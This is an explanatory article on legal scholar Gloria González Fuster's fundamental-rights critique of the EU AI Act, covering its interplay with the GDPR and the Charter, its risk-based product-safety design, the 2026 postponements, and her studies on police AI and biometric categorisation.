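# Gloria González Fuster's fundamental-rights critique of the EU AI Act

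## The AI Act, data protection law and González Fuster's writings on them

Gloria González Fuster (born in Barcelona in 1975) is a legal scholar specialising in European data protection law. Her Vrije Universiteit Brussel staff biography, *Gloria González Fuster*, lists her as an associate professor at the university's Faculty of Law and Criminology and director of its research group on law, science, technology and society. She criticises the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, on fundamental-rights grounds. She argues that the Act mixes product safety with the protection of rights and postpones much of the clarity it should provide. With Michalina Nadolna Peeters, she has argued that the EU's approach to biometrics, the technology that recognises or classifies people by their bodily features, misses people whom a system affects without identifying them. In *Caught Between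 AI and the AI Hype* (2026), she warns that the EU's infatuation with AI, more than AI itself, could destroy the right to personal data protection.

### Two rights in the EU Charter

The EU institutions proclaimed the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU (the EU Charter) in December 2000, but it became binding only in December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty entered into force. Since then it has had the same rank as the EU treaties, as part of primary law, the highest level of EU law. Regulations and directives, which the European Parliament and the Council adopt, are secondary law. The Court of Justice of the EU can declare them invalid if they conflict with the EU Charter.

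Article 7 of the Charter gives everyone the right to respect for their "private and family life, home and communications". Article 8 gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. Whoever processes the data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with either the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. People have the right to access data about them and to have it corrected, and an independent authority must check compliance with these rules. Article 52(1) permits limits on these and other Charter rights if the limits have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to serve a general interest or protect the rights of others.

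Lawyers disagree about whether Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter contain two separate rights. González Fuster and Hijmans (2019) set out both views in *The EU rights to privacy and personal data protection*, a discussion paper for a workshop in Brussels. One argument for a single right is that the older European Convention on Human Rights has no article on personal data, so the Strasbourg court protects such data under the article on private life. The view that there are two rights draws support from the Charter's use of separate articles and from the 2016 *Tele2 Sverige* judgment, in which the Court of Justice described the Article 8 right as distinct from the one in Article 7 and without an equivalent in the Convention.

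The dispute has practical consequences because Article 8, unlike Article 7, guarantees supervision by an independent authority. Some data protection rules also have little to do with privacy in the ordinary sense. González Fuster and Hijmans give the example of EU limits on automated decisions, which can protect people against algorithmic discrimination even if no one has intruded on their private life. The 2019 paper deliberately leaves the matter open, but in her own writing González Fuster treats the two rights as separate.

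### How the GDPR works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, contains the detailed rules. It applies to the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information need not include a name. Under recital 26, one of the regulation's introductory explanatory paragraphs, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, has a means of identifying them that it is reasonably likely to use, such as singling them out. The data subject is the person whom the data concern, and the controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data.

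Under the GDPR, a bank that runs loan applications through scoring software, for example, is the controller. It needs a legal basis for the processing, such as the applicant's consent or a legitimate interest that the applicant's own interests do not override. It has to specify its purposes, collect only the data those purposes require and delete the data when it no longer needs them. The GDPR forbids processing special categories of data, such as health data, unless an exception applies.

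The applicant, as data subject, can ask the bank for the data it holds about her and demand that it correct mistakes. She can also complain to the national data protection authority and challenge its decision in court. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. The Court of Justice interpreted that article broadly in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use.

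In her 2026 article González Fuster sorts data protection rules into three sets: duties of controllers, rights of data subjects, and control by an independent authority. The rules set conditions for processing personal data but do not generally ban it. She also points out that automation was the reason for having them. Lawmakers began to develop them in the late 1960s and the 1970s in response to computers, and the French data protection law of January 1978 already prohibited certain automated decisions by courts and public administrations. For decades data protection law was the main body of EU rules on AI, which helps explain why a data protection specialist would have a view on it.

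### How the AI Act works

The GDPR applies when somebody processes personal data. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies to AI systems, and its requirements depend on what people use them for. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk on its overview page, *AI Act*.

The Act prohibits practices at the highest level of risk. The Commission now counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Another of the nine, prohibited with exceptions, is police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This technology recognises people at a distance by comparing their bodily features with a database.

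High-risk systems rank below prohibited ones, and the Act allows them on conditions. Examples are software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. The Act divides the duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers must, among other things, manage risks and the quality of training data, draw up technical documentation, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements before sale. A deployer uses the system and has fewer duties, though some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they start.

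At the third level, the Act imposes transparency duties. For example, people should be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark AI-generated content. The Act sets no specific requirements for the remaining systems, such as spam filters. The Commission believes that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many systems.

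The two laws often apply to the same event. If the bank in the earlier example buys its scoring software, the software company is the provider under the AI Act, and the bank is both a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. The loan applicant is a data subject under the GDPR and an affected person under the AI Act, a wider category that covers anyone affected by a system's output, even if nobody has identified them. The Act's stated aims are wider than those of most product laws, since they include a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Charter.

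### From ethics guidelines to binding law

The EU's first major text on AI, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, had no legal force. An expert group set up by the Commission issued it on 8 April 2019. The European Parliament's *AI in criminal matters* (2021), a resolution on AI in policing and the courts, still lists the guidelines among its reference documents, but by then the Commission had moved on to legislation. González Fuster recounts in her 2026 article that a view had taken hold that data protection law was necessary but not sufficient for AI, and that ethics guidelines would not fill the gap.

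The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The final text dates from 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August of that year. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 added the ninth prohibition, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The same law postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The basic division by risk has stayed the same. The conditions on credit scoring, recruitment software and most of the other uses that worry González Fuster's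 field have not yet applied to anyone, so judgments of the Act, including hers, cannot yet draw on a record of how those conditions work in practice.

### From the history of a right to the AI Act

According to records at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, González Fuster took degrees in journalism and in modern languages, then worked for several years as an assistant in the European Commission's education and culture department and earned a law degree in 2006. The university awarded her a doctorate on 31 May 2013 for a thesis on how personal data protection emerged as a fundamental right of the EU.

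Springer published the book based on the thesis, *The Emergence of Personal Data Protection as a Fundamental Right of the EU*, in 2014. In it González Fuster treats "law as text", tracing how the new right appeared and its tangled relationship with privacy. Two laws show why the wording matters. The 1995 directive aimed to protect the "right to privacy with respect to the processing of personal data". The GDPR, which came after the book, refers in the corresponding place to the "right to the protection of personal data" and does not mention privacy there.

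González Fuster then asked how this right relates to the statute that spells it out. In *Beyond the GDPR, above the GDPR* (2015), written at the end of November 2015, when the GDPR was close to adoption, she warned that a weak GDPR could also weaken the fundamental right. Article 8 of the Charter is short and partly vague, and the official explanations that accompany it seem to oblige lawyers to interpret it in the light of secondary law.

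She found a solution in the *Google Spain* judgment of May 2014, in which the Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to stop displaying certain results for their name. The Court stated that some provisions of the 1995 directive implement requirements that come directly from Article 8 of the Charter, even though the directive is older than the Charter. González Fuster concludes that these requirements remain in force after the directive is repealed. In her view, courts have to interpret the GDPR in line with them, and any provision that does not allow such an interpretation must be struck down. The Court had already shown that it would do this in another 2014 case, *Digital Rights Ireland*, when it declared the Data Retention Directive invalid.

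The 2015 article also describes the right as a triangle, with the controller's obligations, the data subject's rights and the independent authority as its corners. Each must be respected in its own right. A data subject's request for access makes the controller examine its own conduct, but the controller's obligations exist even if nobody asks. A search engine, for example, must comply with data protection law for millions of people, not only the few thousand who complain.

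This triangle is González Fuster's reading of Article 8, and she acknowledged that it lacked support in the case law. The Court had not explained in detail what the right contains. In *Digital Rights Ireland* it had even implied that a measure leaves the essence of the right intact so long as it includes some data security safeguards, an assertion she called "extremely unfortunate". She and Hijmans noted a similar difficulty in their 2019 paper. The Court had repeatedly described independent supervision as an essential component of data protection, but had not linked it to the essence of the right under Article 52(1).

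Her point about rank is stronger, and it also applies to the AI Act, because the Act is secondary law too. Someone who starts from the Act will ask whether the provider and the deployer have met its requirements, while someone who starts from the Charter has to ask whether the use of the system interferes with a person's rights and, if so, whether Article 52(1) allows the interference. A system can therefore meet the Act's requirements and still violate the Charter. The Act itself could also fall short of the Charter, and nobody could establish that by checking compliance with the Act.

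The Charter has limits as an independent standard because it does not define personal data. As González Fuster acknowledges in her 2026 article, lawyers have always turned to secondary law for the definition, so a narrower definition in the GDPR would in practice also narrow the fundamental right.

### The writings on AI

González Fuster's texts on AI span the whole life of the AI Act, and some of them are older than the law they now help to criticise. They also differ a good deal in kind, from commissioned studies to an interview. In order of date, the main ones are:

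- July 2020: *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, a study for the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, with González Fuster as sole author. It predates the Commission's proposal.
- 2021: a study on biometrics for the Parliament, jointly with Michalina Nadolna Peeters.
- 4 June 2024: a video interview about the AI Act, in Spanish, with Estado Diario, a Chilean online platform for the legal profession. It appeared nine days before the date of the final regulation.
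- 28 January 2025: "Proteger (mejor) los datos más allá del RGPD" ("Protecting data (better) beyond the GDPR"), an opinion article that the Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists under the Spanish periodical *La Ley Privacidad*. The title echoes that of the 2015 article.
- 10 April 2026: *Caught Between AI and the AI Hype*, a peer-reviewed article in a special issue of the Italian journal *Rivista di Diritti Comparati*.
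- May 2026: "Consistency and Interplay with the GDPR", a chapter in Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026), *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a commentary on the Act by academics, practitioners and officials, of which she is one of four editors.

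## Product safety and fundamental rights in one law

To protect fundamental rights, the AI Act uses the methods of EU product law, which also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under a product-safety approach, lawmakers set requirements that a product must meet before sale, and the manufacturer shows that the product meets them. A rights-based approach starts from what a person is entitled to, and anyone who interferes with that entitlement must justify the interference. González Fuster's argument concerns the combination of these two approaches.

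### A CV-sorting tool on its way to market

The provider first has to establish whether its tool is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight domains, including employment, where it covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A listed system can be exempt if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion before sale and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, as the EU law scholar Georgios Pavlidis (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, for example to predict how well someone will work. A provider could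 therefore use the exemption for software that converts CVs to a common format, but almost certainly not for software that ranks applicants.

Article 9 requires a risk management system for high-risk tools. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a tool trained on the CVs of a company's past recruits may rank women lower if most of those recruits were men. The provider would have to estimate how often this happens and how serious it is.

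The provider must also examine its training, validation and testing data for such biases. To find them, it may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if no other data will do, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. These conditions are now in Article 4a, added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, explain the tool's capabilities and limits to employers, and design it so that a person can oversee it. It needs a quality management system that covers all these duties.

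The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Technical standards should supply such details, and the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, so anyone who believes that an AI system breaks the Act has to prove it. Following the standards is voluntary, but Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, expect them to become binding in practice, because a provider that ignores them has to interpret the requirements alone and risks a penalty if it gets them wrong.

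The next step is the conformity assessment. The provider of a CV-sorting tool may do this alone, by checking its quality management and documentation against the Act. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's own procedure, which may also involve a notified body. Once the provider of the CV tool has signed a declaration of conformity, affixed the CE mark and registered the tool, it can sell the tool throughout the EU.

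No public authority needs to examine the tool before it is sold. After the sale, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections or withdraw the tool from the market, but they evaluate it only when they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk.

Smuha and Yeung cite evidence that self-certification works poorly. Derek Larson and Sara Jordan compared toy recalls over two years in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, and in the US, which requires independent verification. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Recall figures depend partly on how actively authorities look for faults, so the gap may overstate the difference in safety. An outside assessor does not guarantee a safe product either. A German notified body certified breast implants that the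 company PIP had filled with industrial silicone. PIP's customers included about 40,000 women in France. The assessors had to audit PIP's quality management system but did not have to inspect the implants.

### The test in Article 52(1) of the Charter

A court applying the EU Charter would approach the same tool differently. Suppose that a ministry uses it to reject applicants, and one of them argues that this interferes with her right to data protection. Under Article 52(1) the ministry would have to satisfy five conditions:

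1. **Basis in law.** A law must provide for the interference, clearly enough for people to foresee it.
2. **Essence of the right.** The interference must leave the core of the right intact. If it does not, no public benefit can justify it.
3. **Legitimate aim.** It must serve a general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. Efficient recruitment to public posts might qualify.
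4. **Necessity.** The ministry must be unable to achieve the aim equally well by less intrusive means, such as a shorter application form.
5. **Proportionality.** The benefit must be large enough to justify the burden on applicants.

A measure can pass the first three tests and still fail. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice accepted that storing everyone's communications data served the fight against serious crime, but struck down the directive because the interference went beyond what was strictly necessary.

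EU legislators also apply the test to their own laws. In recital 14 of the amending regulation, they acknowledge that the new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justify this interference by citing the rights of the people depicted and the ban's narrow scope. The ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people and does not apply if the person consents.

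The CV tool's provider can reduce risk to an "acceptable" level without anyone showing that the employer needs the tool. Under the Charter, a ministry that cannot show necessity loses a legal challenge, however accurate its software is. But the Charter's reach is narrower, because it mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. It usually affects private employers through legislation such as the GDPR.

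### Impact assessments under Article 27

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the part of the Act that comes closest to the Charter test. Article 27 requires it of public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) explain in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that it does not apply to private employers that provide no public services. A public hospital would have to assess the CV tool before using it, while a supermarket chain could use the same tool without an assessment. The bank from the earlier example would have to assess its credit-scoring software but not its recruitment software.

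In the Article 27 assessment, the deployer describes how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they risk. It also explains how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It then normally submits the result to the market surveillance authority. The assessment does not require the deployer to show that it needs the system or that the benefit justifies the interference with people's rights. The GDPR's data protection impact assessment covers necessity and proportionality, and since July 2026 deployers may copy relevant parts of it into the Article 27 assessment.

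Lasek-Markey and Hogan also criticize the lack of an explicit sanction for ignoring Article 27. Article 99(1) may partly fill this gap, because it requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators, including deployers. National law will then determine whether a deployer that skips its assessment has to pay a penalty. Smuha and Yeung worry more about the quality of the assessments. They expect box-ticking to be encouraged by the questionnaire and automated tool that the AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, is to provide.

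### González Fuster on the Act's mixed aims

González Fuster's 2025 opinion article *Regulate fast, figure out the details later*, reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, discusses the Act's mixture of market rules and rights. She traces the rush to regulate AI to 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, before her election as Commission President, promised AI legislation in her first 100 days. She writes that the Commission acknowledged in its 2021 proposal that it could not promote AI without addressing the technology's possible harm to rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression.

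González Fuster thinks people often misunderstand the Act's relationship with fundamental rights. Many other EU measures, such as data spaces and AI factories, exist to support AI, whereas the Act's prime goal is to anchor AI in EU values and constrain its use in line with fundamental rights. But the Act also aims to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of AI and support innovation. She finds the same variety in its provisions, which give roles to both standards bodies and national human rights organisations. They also provide for impact assessments in "some (limited) scenarios" and for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test new systems under an authority's supervision.

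González Fuster concedes that combining product safety and fundamental rights in one law may seem "distracting, if not disturbing", but she does not consider it a major novelty. In her view, EU law often protects fundamental rights while also seeming to do the opposite, and EU data protection law is doing well on a similar foundation. The GDPR's full title supports her comparison because it names both the protection of people and the free movement of personal data.

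Other critics put more weight on the differences between the Act and the GDPR. According to the abstract of *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, the Act departs from the GDPR's rights-based approach, which undermines its ability to protect human rights. González Fuster's comparison answers the objection that a law serving the market cannot protect rights, but it does not show that the Act's methods are adequate, because the GDPR combines its market aim with extensive rights for data subjects and supervision by independent authorities.

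González Fuster argues that the Act differs from other EU digital laws because it defers clarity on "definitions, rules and solutions", sometimes deliberately and sometimes not. She asks why the EU rushed to adopt the Act if it was going to apply its hard law through "sloppy soft law initiatives".

### Four examples of deferred clarity

Her first example is the definition of an AI system. The Commission proposed a broad definition with a list of techniques that it could update. The legislators replaced this with one based on the OECD's, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Smuha and Yeung think this wording seems to exclude traditional rule-based software, and they expect the courts to decide. A program that rejects every applicant without a degree might therefore fall outside the Act, although it could do as much harm as one that learned the same rule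 from past decisions. The 2026 amendment complicates their reading, because its new list of system types for notified bodies includes expert and knowledge-based systems. The Commission's guidelines on the definition do not bind the courts.

From February 2025, the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. González Fuster observed that nobody knew quite what many people should already have acquired. The European Union's amending regulation resolved this uncertainty by weakening the duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any specific level. The Commission is to publish practical examples of how to comply.

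She also wrote that it was still unclear which authorities would apply the Act. A year later, the legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for amending it.

González Fuster's complaint about the guidelines on prohibited practices is partly convincing. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, and the Commission published the guidelines two days later. Firms needed the guidance before the bans applied so that they could change or withdraw their systems in time. She also objects that the Commission stresses its power to amend or withdraw the guidelines unilaterally. Some of this is normal for soft law. As Smuha and Yeung explain, data protection authorities issue guidance on the GDPR's broad principles, and it does not bind courts either. But those authorities usually consult the public on a draft first, and they are independent, whereas the Commission both interprets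 the AI Act and promotes AI.

### The 2026 postponement

The largest delay, which came after her article, affects the high-risk rules. The duties for CV-sorting tools and other stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 EU regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the impact assessments under Article 27.

The European Commission proposed these changes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* in November 2025. In the explanatory memorandum, it linked the proposal to a wider programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. The recitals of the final law give more specific reasons: standards, other guidance and national authorities were all delayed, and applying the duties without them would have raised costs and encouraged different interpretations across the EU.

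Those reasons support González Fuster's diagnosis that the legislators adopted duties before anyone had worked out how to meet them. Her article does not discuss the remedy, so it is unclear whether she would approve of it. Another critical text, *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* in The Regulatory Review, warns that changing core provisions just months before they apply would itself add to legal uncertainty.

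For job applicants, the delay may last beyond 2 December 2027. A provider that puts a CV tool on the market before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the postponement gives providers 16 more months to qualify for it.

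### Do rights work as legal thresholds?

Smuha and Yeung, who worked with the expert group behind the 2019 ethics guidelines, doubt that the Act will protect people effectively and conclude that it may offer little more than "motherhood and apple pie", principles that nobody opposes. Their main objection is that it leaves crucial decisions to the companies it regulates. A provider decides which risks to fundamental rights its tool poses and how much risk is acceptable, though the people who bear the risk might judge it very differently. Standards may not help much, because engineers dominate the committees that write them. CENELEC's rules also call for objectively verifiable requirements and test methods, while a breach of a fundamental right depends on the context and on whether someone can justify the interference.

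Pavlidis reads the Act more favourably. He argues that fundamental rights serve in it as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers". A risk to rights can make a system high-risk, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, as physical harm does. A market surveillance authority can order the withdrawal of a system that endangers rights. Equality bodies and data protection authorities can obtain documentation about the system, and since 2026 they do so through the market surveillance authority. He admits that Article 27 is limited in scope and that national authorities may not be ready.

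Both sides can be right about the text. Pavlidis shows that rights have legal consequences in the Act, but a threshold protects people only if someone other than the provider checks whether a system has crossed it. His best example is the ban on exempting systems that profile people, because it takes part of the decision away from the provider. The risk management duty is a weaker example, since the provider makes the first judgment and an authority may never review it. The Act lets individuals complain and, in some cases, demand an explanation, but neither has to happen before a tool goes on sale.

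González Fuster's position falls between Pavlidis's and that of Smuha and Yeung. Like Pavlidis, she takes the Act's commitment to fundamental rights seriously and treats it as the law's main goal within EU policy on AI. She shares some of Smuha and Yeung's scepticism about how the Act will work, particularly over police facial recognition, where she calls the exceptions a "Trojan horse". But her article does not examine self-assessment by providers, and she does not conclude that the Act will fail to protect people.

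González Fuster wants the Commission to use the considerable power it gained under the Act to issue meaningful guidance, ideally on time, so that everyone can understand their rights and obligations. She also hopes it will apply its rules quickly and effectively and accept that regulating AI was always going to be "a marathon". She does not call for repeal or a new set of rights. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the first thing the provider of a CV tool needs to know. Those guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

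## Police AI and biometrics: who is left unprotected

In her 2020 study *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, González Fuster found that EU debates about regulating AI focused on the digital single market and often treated policing as an afterthought.

### The 2020 study

The study covers predictive policing, facial recognition, criminal justice and border control. Predictive policing software forecasts where and when crimes are likely, or who is likely to commit or suffer them. González Fuster describes the Gangs Violence Matrix, a database that London's Metropolitan Police had used since 2012 to grade people, including minors, as red, amber or green by the risk they posed or faced. In 2018 the UK's data protection authority issued the police an enforcement notice for breaking data protection law.

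Facial recognition had already caused disputes in several EU countries. The Belgian data protection authority found that its use at Zaventem airport had no legal basis and stopped it, and a French court annulled a plan to test it at the entrances of two high schools. Clearview AI, a US company, let police officers upload a photo and search for matches among images it had taken from online platforms.

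The EU was building ETIAS, a border system for screening travellers who do not need a visa. It compares details such as nationality, education and occupation with risk indicators. The rules forbid indicators based on race or religion, but González Fuster warns that the permitted ones could still lead to discrimination.

González Fuster gives two reasons why the GDPR often does not protect people in such cases, although policymakers tended to assume it would. First, when the police process data to prevent or investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 usually applies instead. Second, where the GDPR does apply, its Article 23 lets EU and national legislators restrict people's rights for law enforcement. Nobody had compiled an official overview of how they used that power.

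The directive gives people fewer rights than the GDPR. They have no right to object to the processing or to get a copy of their data. The directive does not explicitly require the police to tell people they are being profiled. The police may also take fully automated decisions that harm someone if a law authorises this and sets safeguards. The directive mentions challenging such a decision only in a recital.

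Two other gaps the study identifies concern data protection law as a whole. The GDPR's special categories of data do not include gender, although there is broad agreement that AI can discriminate by gender. Some predictive policing may also involve no personal data. Software that marks a neighbourhood as a crime hotspot can lead the police to stop more of its residents, even if it contains no information about them. Those residents are "affected persons" in the terms of the later AI Act, but the forecast does not make them data subjects.

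González Fuster recommended that the EU examine national laws and their enforcement, and the GDPR, before deciding what new legislation it needed. She wanted the rules to account for policing from the start, since police exemptions could otherwise cancel the effect of a general AI law. She thought live facial recognition in public places might need special rules, but that regulation should go beyond this. She also called for more openness about EU-funded security research, after finding that many projects published little about their compliance with legal and ethical standards.

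The civil liberties committee was already discussing its own report when González Fuster finished her study, so the Parliament's later demands did not necessarily come from it. On 6 October 2021 the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). The Parliament asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify anyone other than victims of crime. The moratorium was to last until the technology respected fundamental rights, gave unbiased results and operated under strict democratic control, and there was evidence that the police needed it, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament calls for ban on automated recognition in public spaces*. The Parliament also wanted to ban the use of private databases such as Clearview's,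 predictive policing based on behavioural data, and mass scoring of individuals.

### The 2021 study on biometrics

Nine days after that vote, the Parliament's technology panel, STOA, heard a presentation of González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters's study, *Person identification, human rights and ethical principles*. Work on the study had begun in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and it was published in December 2021, according to the European Parliament's *STOA Annual Report 2021* (2022).

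The study examines three categories in the Commission's proposal:

- **Remote biometric identification** is the category that includes live facial recognition.
- **Biometric categorisation** means using biometric data to assign people to categories, such as sex, age, ethnic origin or political orientation.
- **Emotion recognition** means using biometric data to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions.

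According to the abstract, published by González Fuster's research group LSTS, the study found gaps in the proposed approach to all three. Its main, broader argument is that EU law on biometric data focuses on identification and so leaves out many techniques that do not aim to identify anyone but still seriously affect fundamental rights and democracy.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists five of the study's policy options:

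1. Improve the way in which new AI systems can come to count as high-risk.
2. Explicitly ban certain uses of live facial recognition.
3. Set the necessary safeguards for live identification at EU level.
4. Regulate identification from recordings in the same way as live identification.
5. Ban systems that use biometric data to sort people into sensitive categories.

The fourth option responds to a large gap in the proposal. The Commission wanted to ban live identification by the police, with exceptions, but not "post" identification, in which officers search stored footage. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *Remote biometric identification* that "post" uses are far more common. Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* notes that the proposed ban also did not cover local authorities or private companies.

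Other researchers have also questioned the focus on identification. CETaS's *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2024), a British study based partly on interviews with 35 experts, says it is outdated to define biometrics in terms of identification. A separate study for the Parliament proposed a new legal term, "biometrics-based data", for emotion recognition and categorisation. The term was meant to detach both from the GDPR's definition of biometric data, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling*.

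### A camera that guesses gender and mood

Suppose a shopping centre puts a camera above an advertising screen. Software guesses the gender and mood of each person who walks past, chooses an advert and deletes the image a second later. It has no database of faces and stores no identities.

González Fuster reported in 2020 that a consumer institute had sued over a similar system in a Brazilian metro, where cameras detected the emotion, gender and age of passers-by. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) described another in Berlin, which used face scans to offer women cheaper tickets on Equal Pay Day. The researcher Os Keyes told the foundation that such technology reinforces stereotypes and fails for transgender and non-binary people. Both harms can occur even if nobody identifies the person scanned.

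**Personal data.** The GDPR probably applies to the shopping centre's camera, even though it stores nothing. González Fuster's study describes a French case about police drones used during the Covid-19 lockdown. The authorities argued they collected no personal data because officers only watched the footage live and could not identify anyone. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, disagreed because the drones could fly low enough to film people in detail.

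Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as data from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. If a shopping centre analyses a shopper's face and guesses "woman, cheerful", that guess does not meet the definition, but a detailed measurement of her face might, even if the centre never uses it to identify her.

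Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. The camera is not used for that, and gender is not a special category, so the shopping centre could try to rely on its legitimate interest in advertising instead of asking for explicit consent. If the camera guessed ethnicity, Article 9 would probably apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Court of Justice treats processing that can reveal sensitive information as processing of special categories.

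In its 2021 proposal, the Commission copied the GDPR's definition of biometric data, including the condition that the data allow or confirm unique identification, and used the term to define both biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A camera that could not identify anyone might therefore have fallen outside both definitions, in which case a shopping centre using it would not have had to tell people about it. Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Act's treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022) also criticised the proposed definition of categorisation.

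Article 3(34) of the adopted AI Act defines biometric data without the condition about unique identification, so the camera is probably both a categorisation system and an emotion recognition system. Some doubt remains because biometric data must still be personal data, and under recital 14 the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR.

Even so, the shopping centre may use the camera on its customers, because the ban on categorisation does not cover gender and the ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education. It would break the law if it used the same camera to monitor its cashiers' mood.

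The shopping centre must tell passers-by that the system is operating, but the AI Act does not require their consent. From December 2027, guessing moods will also count as a high-risk use, although guessing gender may not. Annex III refers to categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", which could include gender, but recital 54 refers to the characteristics listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, which do not include it. González Fuster criticised that omission in 2020, and it could limit protection under the AI Act too.

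### What changed between the proposal and the Act

The Parliament and the Council changed the rules on all three categories before they adopted the Act.

| Practice | Proposal of 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | Article 5(1)(d): ban with exceptions, including searches for suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Article 5(1)(h): ban with exceptions, a shorter list of crimes, and a maximum sentence of at least four years |
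| Identification from recordings | High-risk, with no special authorisation | High-risk; under Article 26(10), police need authorisation for targeted searches for suspects or convicted people, at the latest within 48 hours |
| Categorisation | Duty to inform people | Article 5(1)(g): ban on inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; some other uses are high-risk |
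| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk if police or migration authorities use it | Article 5(1)(f): ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
| Transparency | Article 52(2): exemption for categorisation that the law permits for fighting crime | Article 50(3): the exemption also covers emotion recognition |

The new ban on categorisation closes much of one gap. It comes close to the study's fifth option and applies whether or not anyone learns the person's identity. But it is narrower than the EU's data protection authorities wanted. In a joint opinion quoted by Access Now, they called for a ban on sorting people by any ground of discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter, explicitly including gender. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*, the Parliament included gender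 in its negotiating position of June 2023. The final text leaves gender out and also exempts some categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement.

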